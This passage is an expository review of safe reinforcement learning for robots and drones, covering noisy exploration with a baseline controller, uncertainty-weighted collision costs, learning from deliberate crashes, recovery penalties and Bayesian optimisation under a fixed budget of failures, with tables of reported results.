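1. In a known state, the learner takes the stored action plus random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. In an unknown state, the baseline flies until the helicopter is back in a known one.
3. After the flight, the algorithm compares the total reward with that of the best flight so far. If the total is more than 5% worse, it discards the flight.
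4. If it keeps the flight, it adds the unknown states as new cases. In known states, it replaces the stored action with the noisy one if δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) is positive.

In the last step, r is the reward, s′ is now the next state, and V is the estimated total of future rewards from a state. A positive δ means the noisy action turned out better than expected.

The parameter σ sets the level of risk. If a stored action is 0.20 and σ is 0.009, about 95% of the noisy actions fall between 0.18 and 0.22. If σ is 0.09, they fall between 0.02 and 0.38, and the helicopter is much more likely to reach an unfamiliar state.

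Because a crash carries a large penalty, the algorithm discards any flight that ends in one and learns nothing from it. More risk can help only by revealing better actions on flights that succeed. In the inequality for when tolerance is worthwhile, crashes count against it and add nothing to H, the later harm that early exposure avoids.

### Where more risk stopped helping

García and Fernández ran 5,000 flights at each setting and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The rewards below are their totals divided by 5,000, so they include the poor flights early in training.

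| Noise σ | Crashes in 5,000 flights | Average reward per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Worse than −36,000 |
| 0.00009 | None | Worse than −36,000 |
| 0.0009 | None | −36,000 |
| 0.009 | A low number | −15,100 |
| 0.09 | More | No better than at 0.009 |

Up to a σ of 0.0009, the added noise improved the flying without causing a crash. Raising σ tenfold from there cut the average penalty by more than half but caused some crashes. Another tenfold increase caused more crashes without further improvement.

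Two rival methods crashed more often. An evolutionary algorithm, which had won the helicopter event at a 2009 competition, scored slightly better, at about −14,300 per flight. Its crashes came early in training, while the noisy learner's came late. The late crashes resemble delayed exposure, but García and Fernández did not test whether earlier crashes would have prevented them.

The other rival did learn from its crashes, by estimating the probability of a crash from each state. At its more cautious settings, it needed about 3,000 flights before this estimate considerably reduced crashes. At every setting, it crashed more and flew worse than the noisy learner. In the paper's business simulation, this rival went bankrupt too rarely to learn the risk at all.

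Hovering is a favourable task because the target is far from the crash limits, so the helicopter moves away from danger as it improves. In the paper's car-parking task, however, the shorter routes to the garage pass closer to an obstacle. With σ at 0.0009, the car never hit anything but parked only slightly better than its baseline. With σ at 0.09, it found a shorter route around the other side of the obstacle but averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts. Raising σ to 0.9 greatly increased the collisions and lowered the reward.

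Noise led the car to a new route that a cautious search might have missed. Routes that hit the obstacle separate the two ways around it, much as a strip of unsafe settings can separate two safe areas in SafeOpt. Since the algorithm discards failed attempts, the car must have found the other way around on an attempt that happened to succeed.

Whether the collisions were worthwhile depends on the penalty for them. Each collision lost 1 point, while good parking earned up to 10. The baseline averaged 4.75 points per attempt and the noisy learner about 6.1, a gain of roughly 680 points over the 500 attempts, or 8.6 points per collision. If the penalty had been 8.6 points larger, the gain during training would have disappeared, although the shorter route would still have been useful afterwards. The helicopter's crashes were equally artificial, since each new flight began with an intact machine.

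### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

The noise setting controls how far the learner strays from its stored actions, and the distance threshold controls when the baseline takes over. Neither limits how severe a failure can be. A slow drift into calm, empty air and a steep roll both have a risk of 1 if they are equally unfamiliar.

A dangerous state can also count as familiar. The distance formula adds differences in position, speed and orientation without weighting them. A difference of 0.3 m in position is trivial, but the simulation records orientation as a quaternion, and a difference of 0.3 in one component is a tilt of about 35 degrees. Unless the software rescales the values, a helicopter tilted past its 30-degree crash limit could be within θ of a stored level hover. García and Fernández accept that failures are unavoidable where known states border error states, and they suggest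 adding a way to detect known states that lead directly to an error.

Setting σ to zero does not remove the risk either. In the parking task, García and Fernández raised the standard deviation of the random steering noise from 0.1 to 0.3 after the copying stage, and the car then collided continually even with σ at zero. A helicopter policy that is safe in one wind may likewise be unsafe in a stronger one.

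The algorithm also never checks whether the baseline can recover from the state in which it takes over. Yun and colleagues' shield simulates the return flight before it accepts an action, but here the baseline takes over as soon as the state becomes unfamiliar, even if a crash is already unavoidable. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix this by handing over gradually. If d is the distance to the nearest case, the baseline acts with probability

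P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),  where x = k(d − θ)/θ + 1

(The paper prints the formula with the shift in the opposite direction, but its description and results match this version.) The number k sets how sharp the handover is. With k at 6, the baseline acts about 12% of the time at half the threshold distance and 73% of the time at the threshold itself. With k at 1, it acts half the time even in a state that exactly matches a stored case, which leaves little room for improvement.

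The follow-up used the same helicopter task and kept σ at 0.009, the setting that had caused crashes before. With k at 1, 3 or 6, the helicopter never crashed in ten runs of 5,000 flights. With k at 12, the handover was almost as abrupt as in the original method, and the crashes returned. The reward with k at 6 was similar to the original's. The noise had therefore produced most of the improvement in flying, while handing over too late had caused most of the crashes. This is strong evidence that a learner does not have to accept some crashes to fly well, at least when a safe baseline is available. With baselines that themselves crashed, the gradual handover reduced crashes but could not eliminate them.

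By the 3/n rule, 50,000 flights without a crash imply a crash rate of at most about 6 in 100,000 for this simulator and these settings. But the choice of σ came from the earlier experiments, in which helicopters crashed. The original paper advises starting with very little noise and increasing it until the policy is good or the damage is high. On a real helicopter, that search could destroy the machine, and García and Fernández observe that the first crash would probably end the learning. The amount of flying would also be a problem, since a run of 5,000 full flights is 30 million steps, or about 35 days in the air at ten steps per second. Both papers leave tests on real machines to future work.

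### Staying close to familiar flight at Delft

Researchers at Delft University of Technology found a similar trade-off without a baseline controller. In *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) gave a learner a rough model of its own motion and a sensor that warned of nearby danger. They divided the states into tiles and compared two ways of choosing the safest action. The *proximity metric* favours actions that lead close to states the learner has already visited. The *operative metric* uses the warnings to mark tiles as safe or possibly fatal, and favours actions that lead to safe tiles.

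In one simulation, a quadrotor had to fly for 150 seconds in a room 10 m across without hitting a wall or leaving its permitted speed range. In the other, an aircraft with slightly altered elevator controls had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude for 60 seconds without stalling.

| Method | Quadrotor runs completed | Average quadrotor flight | Aircraft runs completed | Average aircraft flight |
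|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operative metric | 100% | 150 s | 15.7% | 15.4 s |
| Proximity metric | 44% | 80.5 s | 22% | 35 s |
| Random actions | Not reported | 9.7 s | Not reported | 6 s |

The proximity metric often kept the quadrotor safe by stopping it from exploring. If it began with a turn, it kept circling for the rest of the run. Otherwise, it could drift towards a wall and start braking too late. The operative metric let it explore the room while avoiding every wall.

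The ranking reversed for the aircraft because its altitude responds slowly to the elevator. The operative metric covered only the next 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so a gentle descent seemed safe until it was too late to correct. The proximity metric did better by limiting changes in the flight path, but this again reduced exploration. When neither metric found a safe action, the controller chose an action at random and soon failed.

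*Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues, 2018) describes a related Delft algorithm that requires an escape route as well as familiarity. Before taking an action, the learner looks for a *backup*, a short series of actions that would bring it back near a state it has already visited. If it can't find one, it doesn't take the action. In a simplified quadrotor simulation, this kept the drone out of dangerous states.

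In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a Delft master's thesis, Nunes (2019) used the proximity metric in normal flight and switched to the operative metric when the sensor gave a warning. This combination beat one metric in the quadrotor task and the other in the aircraft task, so Nunes recommends it when engineers don't know which metric will suit the machine.

Nunes also argues that the acceptable level of risk depends on how serious a failure would be. A robot waiter may drop a few plates while it learns, but an aircraft should stay out of unsafe states even if it ends up with a worse policy. The severity of a crash is a good reason to restrict an aircraft's exploration, but the restriction has to match the actual danger. The proximity metric kept the simulated aircraft close to familiar flight, but 78% of its runs still failed.

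## A drone and a model car that learn from slow collisions

In García and Fernández's helicopter simulation, the learner discarded every flight that ended in a crash. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used collisions as training data instead. Their paper makes the clearest case for tolerating mild contact. A robot that steers by camera has to learn what an obstacle looks like just before impact, and they argue that it can learn this only by hitting some. A fast collision could destroy the robot, so its first collisions should be slow, and it should speed up only where its predictions have become reliable.

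The experiments used a simulated quadrotor, a real quadrotor and a model car. Any contact with an obstacle counted as a collision. The method set no limit on the number of collisions, but it penalized each one more heavily the faster the robot was moving.

### How uncertainty lowers the speed

The robot uses a neural network that takes the current camera image and a short sequence of planned movements, and estimates the probability of a collision during those movements. The network is trained on the robot's own runs. The software cuts each run into short pieces and labels a piece 1 if it contains a collision and 0 if it doesn't. To choose a movement, a planner scores every path in a fixed set (190 straight paths for the quadrotors, 49 curves for the car), carries out the first step of the path with the best score, and then plans again.

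A single network can be confidently wrong about an obstacle unlike any in its data. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured how far its estimate depended on chance features of the training, in two ways:

- *Bootstrapping* trains several networks on different resamples of the data. Each resample is as large as the original, but the software draws it at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and more than a third do not appear at all. The networks tend to agree about common situations and disagree about rare ones.
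- *Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units for each prediction. Repeating the prediction with different units switched off gives a range of answers from one network. This is cheaper than training more networks, but it underestimates the uncertainty.

The simulated quadrotor had 50 networks. The real robots had only five, because they had to choose their movements in real time.

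Each prediction starts as a score, which can be any number, and a formula converts the score into a probability. The cautious estimate adds a multiple of the spread before the conversion:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(m + λs)))

Here m is the mean score, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and λ is a caution weight that the designer chooses. Suppose the mean score is −2 and the standard deviation is 1.5. With λ at 0, the estimated collision probability is 0.12. With λ at 2, the adjusted score is 1 and the probability rises to 0.73. If the predictions agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the same caution weight raises the probability only to 0.18.

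The adjustment has to come before the conversion because disagreement is hard to see in probabilities near zero. Scores of −9, −6 and −3 are far apart, but they convert to probabilities of about 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.05, which all look safe.

The planner then adds the expected cost of a collision to the cost of doing the task badly:

total cost = task cost + w · P · v²

where v is the robot's speed and w sets how much collisions matter. Squaring the speed makes the collision cost grow in step with the robot's kinetic energy. With w at 1, the collision term takes these values:

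| Estimated collision probability | At 0.4 m/s | At 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (uncertainty ignored) | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.73 (uncertainty included) | 0.12 | 1.87 |

Quadrupling the speed multiplies the collision cost by 16, so a slow movement with a likely collision can have a lower cost than a fast movement with an unlikely one. Suppose that the task cost is the shortfall from a target of 1.6 m/s and that the collision probability is the same at every speed. The total cost is then lowest at the full 1.6 m/s if that probability is 0.12, and at about 0.7 m/s if it is 0.73. In the second case, unless another direction has a lower cost, the drone keeps heading towards the possible obstacle at less than half the target speed, whereas a strict shield would reject the movement.

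### Three experiments

All three robots trained in rounds. After each round, the software added the new runs to the data and retrained the networks.

| | Simulated quadrotor | Parrot Bebop 2 quadrotor | Model car (1/10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 0.5 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Training | 20 rounds of 20 flights | 5 rounds of 20 flights | 10 rounds of 20 drives |
| Repeats per setting | 5 | 5 | 2 |
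| Caution weights λ | 0 and several higher values | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Collisions with caution | Slower | Substantially fewer, especially at speed | 13% fewer above 0.6 m/s |
| Final performance with caution | Worse if λ was too high | Below target | About the same |

The simulated quadrotor had to fly past a single cylinder, using a camera image of only 16 by 16 pixels. When it ignored uncertainty, it came close to its target speed by the end of training but collided at high speed along the way. Raising λ made both the collisions and the learning slower, and at the highest values the quadrotor never reached the best performance.

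Kahn and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimate was useful or whether any extra caution would have worked as well. They replaced λs with a constant that was the same for every image and every movement. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and worsened performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but performance fell sharply. A constant that large pushes almost any estimated collision probability close to 1, so the drone gets the same penalty for speed in open air as in front of the cylinder. The uncertainty estimate gave a better trade-off because it slowed the drone only in some places.

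When the drone ignored uncertainty, raising the collision weight w did not help either, probably because w multiplies the estimated probability. If the network wrongly estimates the chance of a collision at one in a thousand, a tenfold increase in w has the same effect as raising that estimate to one in a hundred, which is still too low to slow the drone.

The car's result is much weaker than the simulation's. The car drove for about 15 minutes in each run and could hit obstacles at full speed. Switches on its front bumper registered the contact. By the end, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision. The 13% difference in fast crashes could easily be chance, because there were only two runs per setting.

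### A slow round without a collision

The Bebop had to fly around one obstacle. The cautious version had fewer collisions in training, but it took longer to approach the target speed and was still below it after five rounds. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the drone may have settled into a mediocre way of flying because nothing in the method encouraged it to look for a better one, or that its uncertainty estimates may have been too high, which would leave it permanently slow.

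The paper shows flights from the first three rounds of one training run. The drone flew slowly in the first round and did not collide, flew faster in the second and hit the obstacle, and flew around it at high speed in the third. It learned quickly, but not in the order the theory describes, because it collided only after speeding up. Slow flights without a collision also add data and can bring the networks into agreement, so the drone may speed up without ever having had a gentle collision. This is a small-scale case of delayed exposure, but it is only one example, and the drone started with data from six practice flights by a human pilot, which included two crashes.

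To protect the Bebop, a pilot took control whenever a crash was imminent. The algorithm recorded each takeover as a collision, so the drone learned partly from crashes that never happened. This weakens the claim that a robot has to collide to learn about collisions. Training requires images with correct labels, and those labels can come from a bumper switch, a distance sensor or a pilot. Physical contact is necessary only when no other source of labels is available or reliable.

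Kahn and colleagues compared versions with different degrees of caution, but none that ruled out contact, for instance with a distance sensor and a shield. Their results support slow collisions over fast ones but do not show whether slow collisions are better than no collisions.

### 11,500 crashes at Carnegie Mellon

Letting a robot hit things can be the simplest way to label a large amount of data, because pilots get tired and distance sensors can miss glass. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) did this in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, without trying to reduce the number of collisions. They fitted a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 with a protective hull. The drone flew in a straight line in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and set off again. It crashed 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over 40 hours of flight, or about once every 12 seconds.

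The accelerometer recorded the moment of each impact. The software labelled images from the start of each flight as safe to fly into and images from just before the impact as unsafe, and it ignored those in between. A network trained on these labels then steered the drone by comparing the left, middle and right of the camera image. (This is supervised learning, since the drone didn't pursue a reward, but it faces the same question about contact.)

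In six test environments, the drone flew an average of 22 to 115 metres before a collision, roughly two to nine times as far as a drone that steered by depth estimates from the same kind of image. The largest gain came at a corner with glass doors, where depth estimates tend to fail. People who flew the drone by its camera image alone got further in four of the six environments, but the trained drone beat them in a narrow hallway, with and without chairs.

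Each result is an average of only five flights, and two of the test environments had also appeared in the training data. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the crashes, because the rival system had learned from depth images rather than from flights. Gandhi and colleagues did not try fewer crashes, slower ones or near misses, but they did show that a large number of collisions can be affordable. The hulls were cheap and easy to replace, so they considered the cost of even a catastrophic failure negligible. In the inequality for when tolerance is worthwhile, they accepted a very large n because c and C were so small.

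### What a recoverable collision should cost

Model cars are even better suited to this kind of learning, since a car that hits a wall doesn't fall. In *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (2017), a follow-up to the work of Kahn and colleagues, a car detected its own collisions and backed away. It needed a person's help only when it flipped over, about once every 30 minutes. After training on four hours of data, it could drive through much of a real indoor environment at 1.2 m/s, using only its camera.

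The learner still needs a sensible penalty for each collision, and in *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) found a flaw in the usual one. They trained a model car to race around a track bounded by flexible hoses. After a collision, a separate controller drove the car away from the wall at no more than 1 m/s, and the race continued. The reward included a penalty proportional to the car's speed just before impact.

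Standard RL software treats a collision as the end of the run and counts all later reward as zero. The car therefore loses the value of all its future driving on top of the stated penalty. Honda and colleagues call this extra loss the *hidden collision penalty*. In one of their simulations, recovery took an average of 38 steps, or about two seconds. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a car that recovers in that time keeps 0.99³⁸, or about 68%, of the value of driving on, rather than the 0% that standard software assigns. Treating recovery as if it took a single step is the opposite mistake, because the car then loses almost none of that value.

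ReBound penalises the learner for the time that recovery actually takes. It also *centres* the rewards, subtracting a running average from each one to keep the learner's estimates stable. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a collision on three simulated tracks.

| Treatment of a collision in training | Small indoor track | Moscow circuit | Oschersleben circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
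| Recovery almost free | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End of the run | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| End of the run, centred rewards | 23% | 73% | 63% |
| Recovery time charged | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Recovery time charged, centred rewards (ReBound) | 3% | 30% | 33% |

When recovery carried almost no penalty, the car drove too aggressively and crashed on every test drive. Penalising recovery time did worse than the standard treatment on both large circuits when used alone, but combining it with centred rewards reduced collisions on all three tracks and increased the car's reward. Penalising a mild collision too heavily can therefore lead to more collisions. But the benefit depends on the learning algorithm. When Honda and colleagues added ReBound to another algorithm, the reward rose on two tracks and fell on the third.

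On a real track, the ReBound car averaged 2.0 m/s, while a car with the standard treatment averaged 1.36 m/s. Each figure comes from a single training run. Both cars could always recover because the track had soft walls and they couldn't leave it. Honda and colleagues leave irrecoverable failures to future work.

For some robots, a collision does end the run, and the hidden penalty is then appropriate. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a drone that learned to race in simulation. Its designers removed the explicit penalty for hitting a gate because it hindered learning and was redundant, since the drone already lost future reward when the run ended.

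### Starting slowly without ending slowly

Caution kept the Bebop drone below its target speed, but later work on a model car suggests this is avoidable. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a car to drive fast over rough ground, where the main dangers were high-speed crashes and rollovers. The car started with a low speed limit, which the algorithm raised as the predictions for faster driving improved.

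RACER judges those predictions by their *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose an action has a 95% chance of earning 100 points and a 5% chance of ending in a rollover worth nothing. Its ordinary average is 95, but the average of its worst 10% of outcomes is 50, because half of them are rollovers. RACER combines the predictions of several networks before it takes this average, so one network's prediction of a bad outcome can be enough to lower the estimate. In one simulated rollover, only one network predicted the danger, and the CVaR dropped sharply while the ordinary average stayed high.

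On a real outdoor course, the car trained with RACER failed twice during training, and never above 2 m/s. A car trained with a standard algorithm failed four times, including twice above 2 m/s. The RACER car also ended up faster, at 3.32 m/s compared with 2.92 m/s. These counts are tiny, but simulations with five runs per method showed the same pattern. On flat ground, RACER averaged 69 rollovers during training and reached 6.8 m/s, while the standard algorithm averaged 287 and reached 5.9 m/s. Without the gradual speed limit, RACER's rollovers rose to 108 and its final speed hardly changed, so starting slowly had prevented many failures.

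Stachowicz and Levine suggest that frequent crashes may hamper learning, because the networks use part of their capacity to fit rare disasters. If so, severe failures hinder learning as well as being expensive. But too much caution also hurt performance, which fell dramatically when the algorithm considered only the worst 5% of outcomes or fewer.

Slowing down is also not always the safe response. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, adapted Kahn and colleagues' method for a simulated robot among pedestrians and removed speed from the uncertainty penalty. They point out that a vehicle that brakes on a highway whenever it is unsure creates a new danger. They also reversed the order of caution, so that their robot sought out unfamiliar situations early in training and avoided them later, because too much early caution would have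 kept it from finding a good policy. This is reasonable in a simulator, where collisions do no damage, but a physical robot trained this way would take the most risk when it has learned least.

### When slow contact still brings a drone down

Kahn and colleagues assume that slow collisions are mild. That is usually true for a small car, but a drone also has to stay in the air afterwards. In *Whisker-based Tactile Flight for Tiny Drones*, Ye, de Croon and Hamaza (2025) used a 44-gram quadrotor to test very gentle contact. The quadrotor feels its way along walls with two thin wire whiskers. They flew it along a smooth wall four times at each combination of three speeds (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 m/s) and six whisker angles.

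Some of these 72 flights ended in a crash, although the whiskers press on the wall with only thousandths of a newton of force. Whiskers set at 0 or 15 degrees bent sideways and twisted the drone about its vertical axis faster than it could correct. The drone completed all 36 flights with whiskers at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. A cost function based on speed alone would have given the same value for the safe and unsafe angles.

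Ye and colleagues also trained a network on data from flights along walls to estimate distance from how much the whiskers bent. Near glass, its estimates were better than those of a laser distance sensor. Contact can therefore provide information that a common sensor gets wrong, which partly answers the objection that a sensor could have labelled the collisions instead.

Twisting was also the problem when Pham, Eschmann and colleagues (2026), in *HoLoArm*, pushed the arms of two hovering drones. The rigid drone recovered from pushes that made it roll or pitch, but crashed when pushed so that it turned about its vertical axis. The drone with flexible arms recovered from both kinds of push. In a simulated glancing collision, Girardi, Maquignaz and Mintchev (2025), in *Bioinspired Soft Quadrotors Jointly Unlock Agility, Squeezability, and Collision Resilience*, found that their soft ring-shaped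 frame reduced the peak load by a factor of up to 39 and the destabilising torque by a factor of 15, compared with a rigid drone of the same mass.

In Girardi and colleagues' simulations, a frame that was too soft collapsed before absorbing the impact, so the rigid parts inside struck one after another. The best stiffness increased with impact speed, so the best frame for practising slow collisions may not be the best for surviving a fast one later.

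Damage can also build up over many mild contacts. *Bumper Drone* (2026) describes a quadrotor that repeatedly bumps a surface with its horn-shaped bumpers. Rigid horns gave it a smooth pitch response, but they could not absorb the collision energy, so repeated collisions damaged the quadrotor. A cost function based only on the speed of each impact does not account for this accumulated damage.

A drone's planned route can even include collisions. In *Design, Contact Modeling, and Collision-inclusive Planning of a Dual-stiffness Aerial RoboT (DART)*, Kumar, Patnaik and Zhang (2025) built a drone that can lock its arms for a strong rebound or release them for a softer one, and planned routes in which it bounces off walls. They considered impact speeds of up to 1.5 m/s, a limit they chose to suit the size of their laboratory. A rule against all contact would exclude some of the routes this drone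 was built to fly.

How heavily to penalize speed depends on the recovery controller as well as the frame. In the wall tests by Hermeler and colleagues, the stock autopilot failed about 2.8 times as often at 5 m/s as at 3 m/s. Failures rose roughly with the square of the speed, so a penalty proportional to that square would have suited the drone fairly well. With the learned recovery mode, the failure rate was 18% at the lower speed and 14% at the higher one. The samples are small, but the same penalty would probably have made a drone with this mode more cautious about speed than it needed to be.

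That drone also recovered from 15 consecutive impacts at about 5 m/s in a single flight without repairs. It hit the wall once every 21 seconds, close to the pace at which Gandhi and colleagues collected their crashes. With a flat wall, a motion-capture system and a few metres of free space behind the drone, it could in principle gather collision data at speeds that Kahn and colleagues would have considered too dangerous. But Hermeler and colleagues were testing recovery and did not use the impacts to teach the drone to avoid walls.

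Other drone developers allow collisions only in simulation. *SIGN* (2025) trains a policy to fly a drone to the place shown in a photograph. The simulated drone could hit obstacles freely during training, because enforcing safety would have greatly hindered exploration in narrow rooms. *SIGN* adds a separate safety module for real flights, and if that module fails, the drone's first real collision happens in use.

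## Robots given a fixed number of allowed failures

Kahn and colleagues penalised each collision but did not limit their number. A designer with ten spare parts may prefer to set a limit. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, developed a method that allows B failures in T trials and grows more cautious as the failures run out. Like SafeOpt, it tunes a controller's settings between trials rather than choosing actions state by state. Both use *Bayesian optimisation*, in which a search rule picks each trial using a statistical model of the earlier ones. The method counts each trial that goes wrong as one failure, however many moments of contact occur within it.

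Marco and colleagues compare the learner to a child who falls several times while learning to ride a bicycle. Their industrial example is a drill that breaks a few bits while it learns to drill faster. For driverless cars, where a failure could kill someone, they recommend methods that forbid any failure.

### A requirement that rises with each failure

The problem they set is

minimise f(x)  subject to  g₁(x) ≤ 0, …, g_G(x) ≤ 0  and  Σ Γ(xₜ) ≤ B

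Here x is a set of controller settings, and f(x) measures how badly the controller performs with them. Each g measures something that must stay within a limit, such as how far a cart rolls. Γ(xₜ) is 1 if trial t breaks any limit and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all T trials. The final settings must meet every limit, but up to B trials along the way may break one or more. The budget B limits the total number of failures in a single training run, whereas the cost limit in a CMDP applies to an average over many runs.

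The algorithm controls risk through ρ, the probability of safety that it requires of the next trial. A lower ρ means more tolerance. (At one point the paper describes a large ρ as the tolerant setting, which is the reverse of how its formulas work.) To adjust ρ smoothly, the algorithm converts it into a position z on the standard bell curve. A ρ of 0.50 corresponds to a z of 0, a ρ of 0.10 to −1.28, and a ρ of 0.99 to 2.33. After each trial, z changes by

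u = (z_safe − z) · Γ/ΔB + (z_risk − z) · ΔB/(2ΔT)

where ΔB is the number of failures left, ΔT is the number of trials left, z_safe is 2.33 (a ρ of 0.99) and z_risk is −2.33 (a ρ of 0.01). The left-hand term acts only after a failure and pulls the requirement up, more strongly when few failures remain. The right-hand term always pulls it down, more strongly when many failures remain for the trials that are left.

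Suppose the robot is allowed B = 10 failures in T = 100 trials, and the requirement ρ starts at 0.10. If the first trial fails, 9 failures and 99 trials remain. The upward pull is (2.33 + 1.28)/9, or about 0.40, and the downward pull is about 0.05. So z rises from −1.28 to −0.93, and the requirement rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. If the first trial succeeds, only the downward pull acts, and the requirement falls to about 0.09.

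Neither change affects how the algorithm chooses its second trial, because it has only two search methods and switches between them at a ρ of 0.5. Above 0.5, it considers only settings whose estimated probability of safety is at least ρ. At or below 0.5, it multiplies each setting's promise by its probability of safety and picks the setting with the highest result, so it can pick a very promising setting that will probably fail. By the formula, four failures in a row at the start would raise ρ to 0.18, 0.28, 0.41 and then 0.55, which would switch the algorithm to the cautious search until two safe trials switched it back.

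The requirement changes more abruptly near the end of the budget. When a failure leaves only one more in the budget, the requirement jumps almost to 0.99, and it stays there once none is left. But if the failures left outnumber the trials left, it drops to 0.01, since the learner can no longer exceed the budget. The algorithm therefore lets the learner use up its allowed failures and gives no credit for leaving any unused.

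The budget is also a target that the robot can exceed, because requiring a 0.99 probability of avoiding failure still allows up to a 1% chance of failure in every remaining trial, even if the model is right.

### Rivals that could also fail

Marco and colleagues tested the method on two standard mathematical functions that stand in for a machine, one with six settings (Hartmann) and one with ten (Michalewicz). They scattered separate unsafe areas over each function, allowed 10 failures in 100 trials, and repeated every test 50 times. They compared the method with EIC, which multiplies the expected improvement from a combination of settings by the probability that it is safe, and PESC, which picks the trial expected to reveal most about where the best safe combination lies. Neither accounts for how many failures remain, so the researchers stopped each one when it had used up its allowed failures.

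*Regret* in the table is the gap between the best safe result found and the best possible one, so lower is better.

| Method | Safe trials, six settings | Regret, six settings | Safe trials, ten settings | Regret, ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure budget | 90% | 0.09 | 28% | 0.70 |
| PESC | 61% | 0.14 | 16% | 0.74 |
| EIC | 68% | 0.33 | 15% | 0.75 |

The percentages of safe trials are shares of the 100 trials allowed, not of the trials each method ran. With six settings, EIC averaged 68 safe trials and at most 10 failures, so at least 87% of the trials it ran were safe. The budgeted learner kept learning for longer because it spread its failures out, though its failure rate per trial was not much lower than EIC's. With ten settings, the budgeted learner averaged 28 safe trials. A full run of 100 trials within the budget would have included at least 90 safe ones, so most of its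 runs must have stopped early or exceeded the budget.

The lower regret may come entirely from the method's new search rule rather than from the failure budget. The rule estimates how low the best cost could be and looks for settings where the predicted cost is likely to cross that level steeply. With six settings and no constraints, it had a regret of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for plain expected improvement, which EIC builds on. The experiments do not pair the new rule with a fixed level of caution, or the old rule with the failure budget. The advantage over PESC is also small compared with the variation between runs.

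The robotic test was a simulated cart that balances a pole. The learner tuned four numbers that determine how strongly the cart reacts to its own position and speed and to those of the pole. A trial failed if the cart went past the end of its rail. On a real rig, someone would then have to reset the cart, which is inconvenient but not disastrous. The experiment allowed 15 failures in 100 trials and was repeated ten times. The budgeted learner found a better controller than EIC or PESC did.

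These comparisons suggest that a learner allowed ten failures should keep track of them. They cannot show that allowing ten failures is better than allowing none, because every method compared allows failure.

### Crashes that return no data

The bicycle comparison assumes that the rider learns from a fall. In the failure-budget algorithm, a failed trial is as informative as a successful one because the learner receives both the cost and the amount by which the trial broke the limit. A real robot that falls over halfway through a trial may not provide either measurement.

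*Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) addresses this harder case, in which the learner finds out only that the robot crashed. After a success, it receives a performance score and a measurement of whatever might cause a crash. Engineers often handle the missing data by giving every crash a fixed bad score. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that this is awkward because the usual statistical models rest on the assumption that similar settings have similar scores. It takes expert knowledge to choose a penalty that doesn't create an abrupt change in scores at the edge of the crash region.

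Marco and colleagues give a crash no score. Their method, EIC², has one model for performance, which ignores crashes, and another for the cause of crashes, which uses them. Let g be the measured quantity and c the unknown limit above which the robot crashes:

- After a success with measurement y, the model concludes that g is close to y and below c.
- After a crash, it concludes only that g is above c, with no value above c favoured over another.

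The model also estimates c itself, always placing it above the highest value measured in a successful trial. If the predicted value at some new setting is μ, with uncertainty σ, the estimated probability of safety is

P(safe) = Φ( (c − μ)/σ )

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. With a limit of 112, a setting predicted to reach 104 with an uncertainty of 4 is safe with probability 0.98. One predicted to reach 110 with the same uncertainty is safe with probability 0.69.

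They tested the method on Solo, a light four-legged robot that was learning to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps need more current. If the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut the motors down, and the robot lands badly. They measured the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors, and nobody knew the limit in advance. The learner tuned four numbers that set how stiffly the knees and hips followed the planned jump.

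The run lasted 50 trials. Ten crashes occurred in one corner of the search space, where the joints were stiffest. Most of the high jumps came between trials 12 and 34, mixed in with failures, and the best came at trial 26, close to the crash region. When the researchers repeated that jump ten times, it averaged 0.784 m at about 104 amps. Engineers had reported a best jump of 0.65 m after extensive manual tuning. Marco and colleagues describe the gain as 34%, which fits if height is measured from the robot's resting position at 0.25 m. The gain is 21% if height is measured from the ground.

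### How much a crash teaches

The jumping experiment supports the claim that failures are informative, but the information was narrow. A crash showed only that the current had exceeded the limit, not by how much or how high the robot would have jumped with slightly less current. Together, the crashes and the readings from successful jumps gave an estimated limit of 112 amps, which engineers could build into a later safety mechanism. This is an example of H in the inequality for when tolerance is worthwhile, since failures in training could prevent failures in use.

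The estimate is rougher than it looks because successful jumps gave only a lower bound on the limit. No crash supplied a current reading that could give an upper bound, so the figure depends partly on the model's starting assumptions. In simulated tests with a known limit, the estimates were close but on average slightly too high, which is the more dangerous error. Marco and colleagues also note that an expert could approximate the limit from the manufacturer's motor data, without any crashes. However, a cautious guess of 100 amps would have ruled out the best jump.

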